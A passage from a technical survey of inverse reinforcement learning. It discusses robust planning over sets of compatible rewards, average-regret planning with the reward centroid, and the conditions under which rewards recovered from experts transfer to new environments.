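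A reward is acceptable only if no policy beats the expert by more than Δ under it, so any policy gives a valid cut. An imperfect planner can therefore wrongly accept a reward, but it won't wrongly remove one unless the returns are misestimated. In a linear MDP, the data from CATY-IRL's reward-free exploration would be enough for all the planning calls, so the search would need no new episodes.

Huang and colleagues use the cuts to find a policy with a high worst-case return in a new environment that shares the old one's features. An agent and an adversary take turns. The agent plans for the rewards the adversary has chosen so far, and the adversary uses cuts to find an accepted reward under which the agent's past policies do badly. Both add random noise to their choices. After T rounds, the average of the agent's policies has a worst-case return within order k²/√T of the best possible, where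 k is the number of features.

In one experiment, an expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid that also had a fifth type. The agent avoided the new terrain completely and otherwise favoured the same types as the expert. That is sensible if the new terrain might be dangerous, but an agent using this rule would also avoid a harmless shortcut. The stated rule doesn't fully explain the result, because if each square's features only mark its terrain, weights of −1 on every type give all policies the same worst case. Some other detail, perhaps the treatment of the goal, must have broken the tie.

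Another experiment used a cart that balances a pole, with an unfamiliar block on each side. Given one expert who kept away from the blue block, the agent avoided both blocks. Given a second expert as well, who passed the yellow block, it moved more freely on that side. The cart's state is continuous, so search by cuts has worked outside tabular problems. However, the agent had only two blocks to learn about, and its approximate planner lacked the accuracy that the theorem assumes. The agent also maximised worst-case return, so the experiment doesn't show that minimising worst-case regret is feasible at this scale.

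### Planning with the average reward

A user who minimises average regret instead of worst-case regret avoids the hard maximisation. The average of J*(r) over the accepted rewards doesn't depend on the user's policy. Because returns are linear in the reward, the average of J^π(r) equals the policy's return under the average reward. The policy with the smallest average regret is therefore the best policy for the average reward, and a single planning call finds it.

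Minimising average regret does not protect against the worst case. Always serving cake and tossing a coin both have an average regret of 1 over the cake reward and the swapped reward, so they tie under this criterion.

The average also depends on how the user limits the set. Lazzati and Metelli show that letting every reward range from −1 to 1 favours some expert policies over others. Their example with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies. If we draw a reward at random and the discount factor is close to 1, one of these policies is optimal with probability 1/6 instead of 1/4. They therefore limit the optimal policy's values and advantages instead of the rewards, so that every deterministic policy has the same volume of rewards. These volumes may no longer be equal in the new environment.

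The average over this set is the reward centroid. For a deterministic expert, it is the reward described earlier, which is 1 for the expert's actions and 0 for the alternatives. For a softmax expert who visits every state, it is log π(a | s), up to a rescaling that doesn't affect planning.

These formulas make the centroid easy to compute, but they don't include the transitions, so it may transfer poorly. It rewards repeating the expert's actions wherever they now lead. Suppose roadworks swap the destinations of the commuter's two roads. The centroid still favours the motorway, even though the commuter may have taken it only to reach the ring road. When the muffin runs out, the centroid assigns 0 to both cake and soup, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

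Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. On a 10 × 10 grid, the expert moved right for a few steps and stopped. In the new environment, each movement action took the agent in the opposite direction. Planning with the centroid produced a policy much like one designed to match how often the expert took each action in each state. The simulations used the expert's exact policy. They compared behaviour, not returns under a true reward, so they don't show whether the expert would have liked the result.

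With a softmax expert, estimating the centroid accurately in every state takes a lot of data. Suppose there are 100 states and five actions, the expert takes each action with probability at least 5%, and a trajectory reaches the least-visited state with probability 10%. The bound for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence is then about 36 million trajectories. Lazzati and Metelli say their approach is limited to tabular problems. A classifier could estimate log π in a large state space, as GenPQR does, but Lazzati and Metelli note that earlier work found this reward could lead to errors in new environments.

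### Guarantees of transfer

Watching the expert in a second environment can reduce regret more than any hedging can. If an optimal expert chooses cake at a single dinner without muffins, then cake must be at least as good as soup, and the regret of serving cake falls to zero.

For softmax experts, observing a second environment can determine the reward almost completely. One environment leaves terms in V undetermined, and these terms depend on its transitions, so a reward that fits the expert in one environment usually won't fit in another. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in inverse reinforcement learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that the reward is unique up to a constant if the learner knows both experts' policies exactly and a matrix built from the two sets of transitions satisfies a rank condition.

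Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the transferability of rewards recovered via regularized inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this condition is not enough when the learner has only demonstrations. In the commuter example, the commuter originally takes the motorway on 80% of mornings, and we want to know how much more the ring road is worth than the town centre. If roadworks always divert the back road to the ring road, the change in the commuter's log-odds of taking the motorway equals this difference in value. If they divert it on only 1% of mornings, at random and after the commuter has chosen, the change is a hundredth as large, so measuring the difference with the same precision takes about 10,000 times as many mornings. The rank condition holds in both cases because it depends only on whether the environments differ, not on how much.

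Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how much the experts' environments differ using principal angles, which describe how far two flat surfaces are from being parallel. Each expert's compatible rewards form such a surface, and the true reward lies where the surfaces cross. A small error in either surface moves the crossing point only slightly if they cross at a wide angle, but can move it a long way if they are nearly parallel. They prove that a reward learned from at least two experts transfers to any new transitions if the experts' environments differ enough by this measure. With a single expert, they prove transfer only to small changes in the transitions, under a further condition.

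These guarantees are for finite state and action spaces. Linear rewards might make the task easier in larger problems, since the second environment would only have to separate rewards that differ in d weights per stage. But someone would still have to find an environment that differs from the first in the directions needed to separate those rewards, and have the expert act in it.
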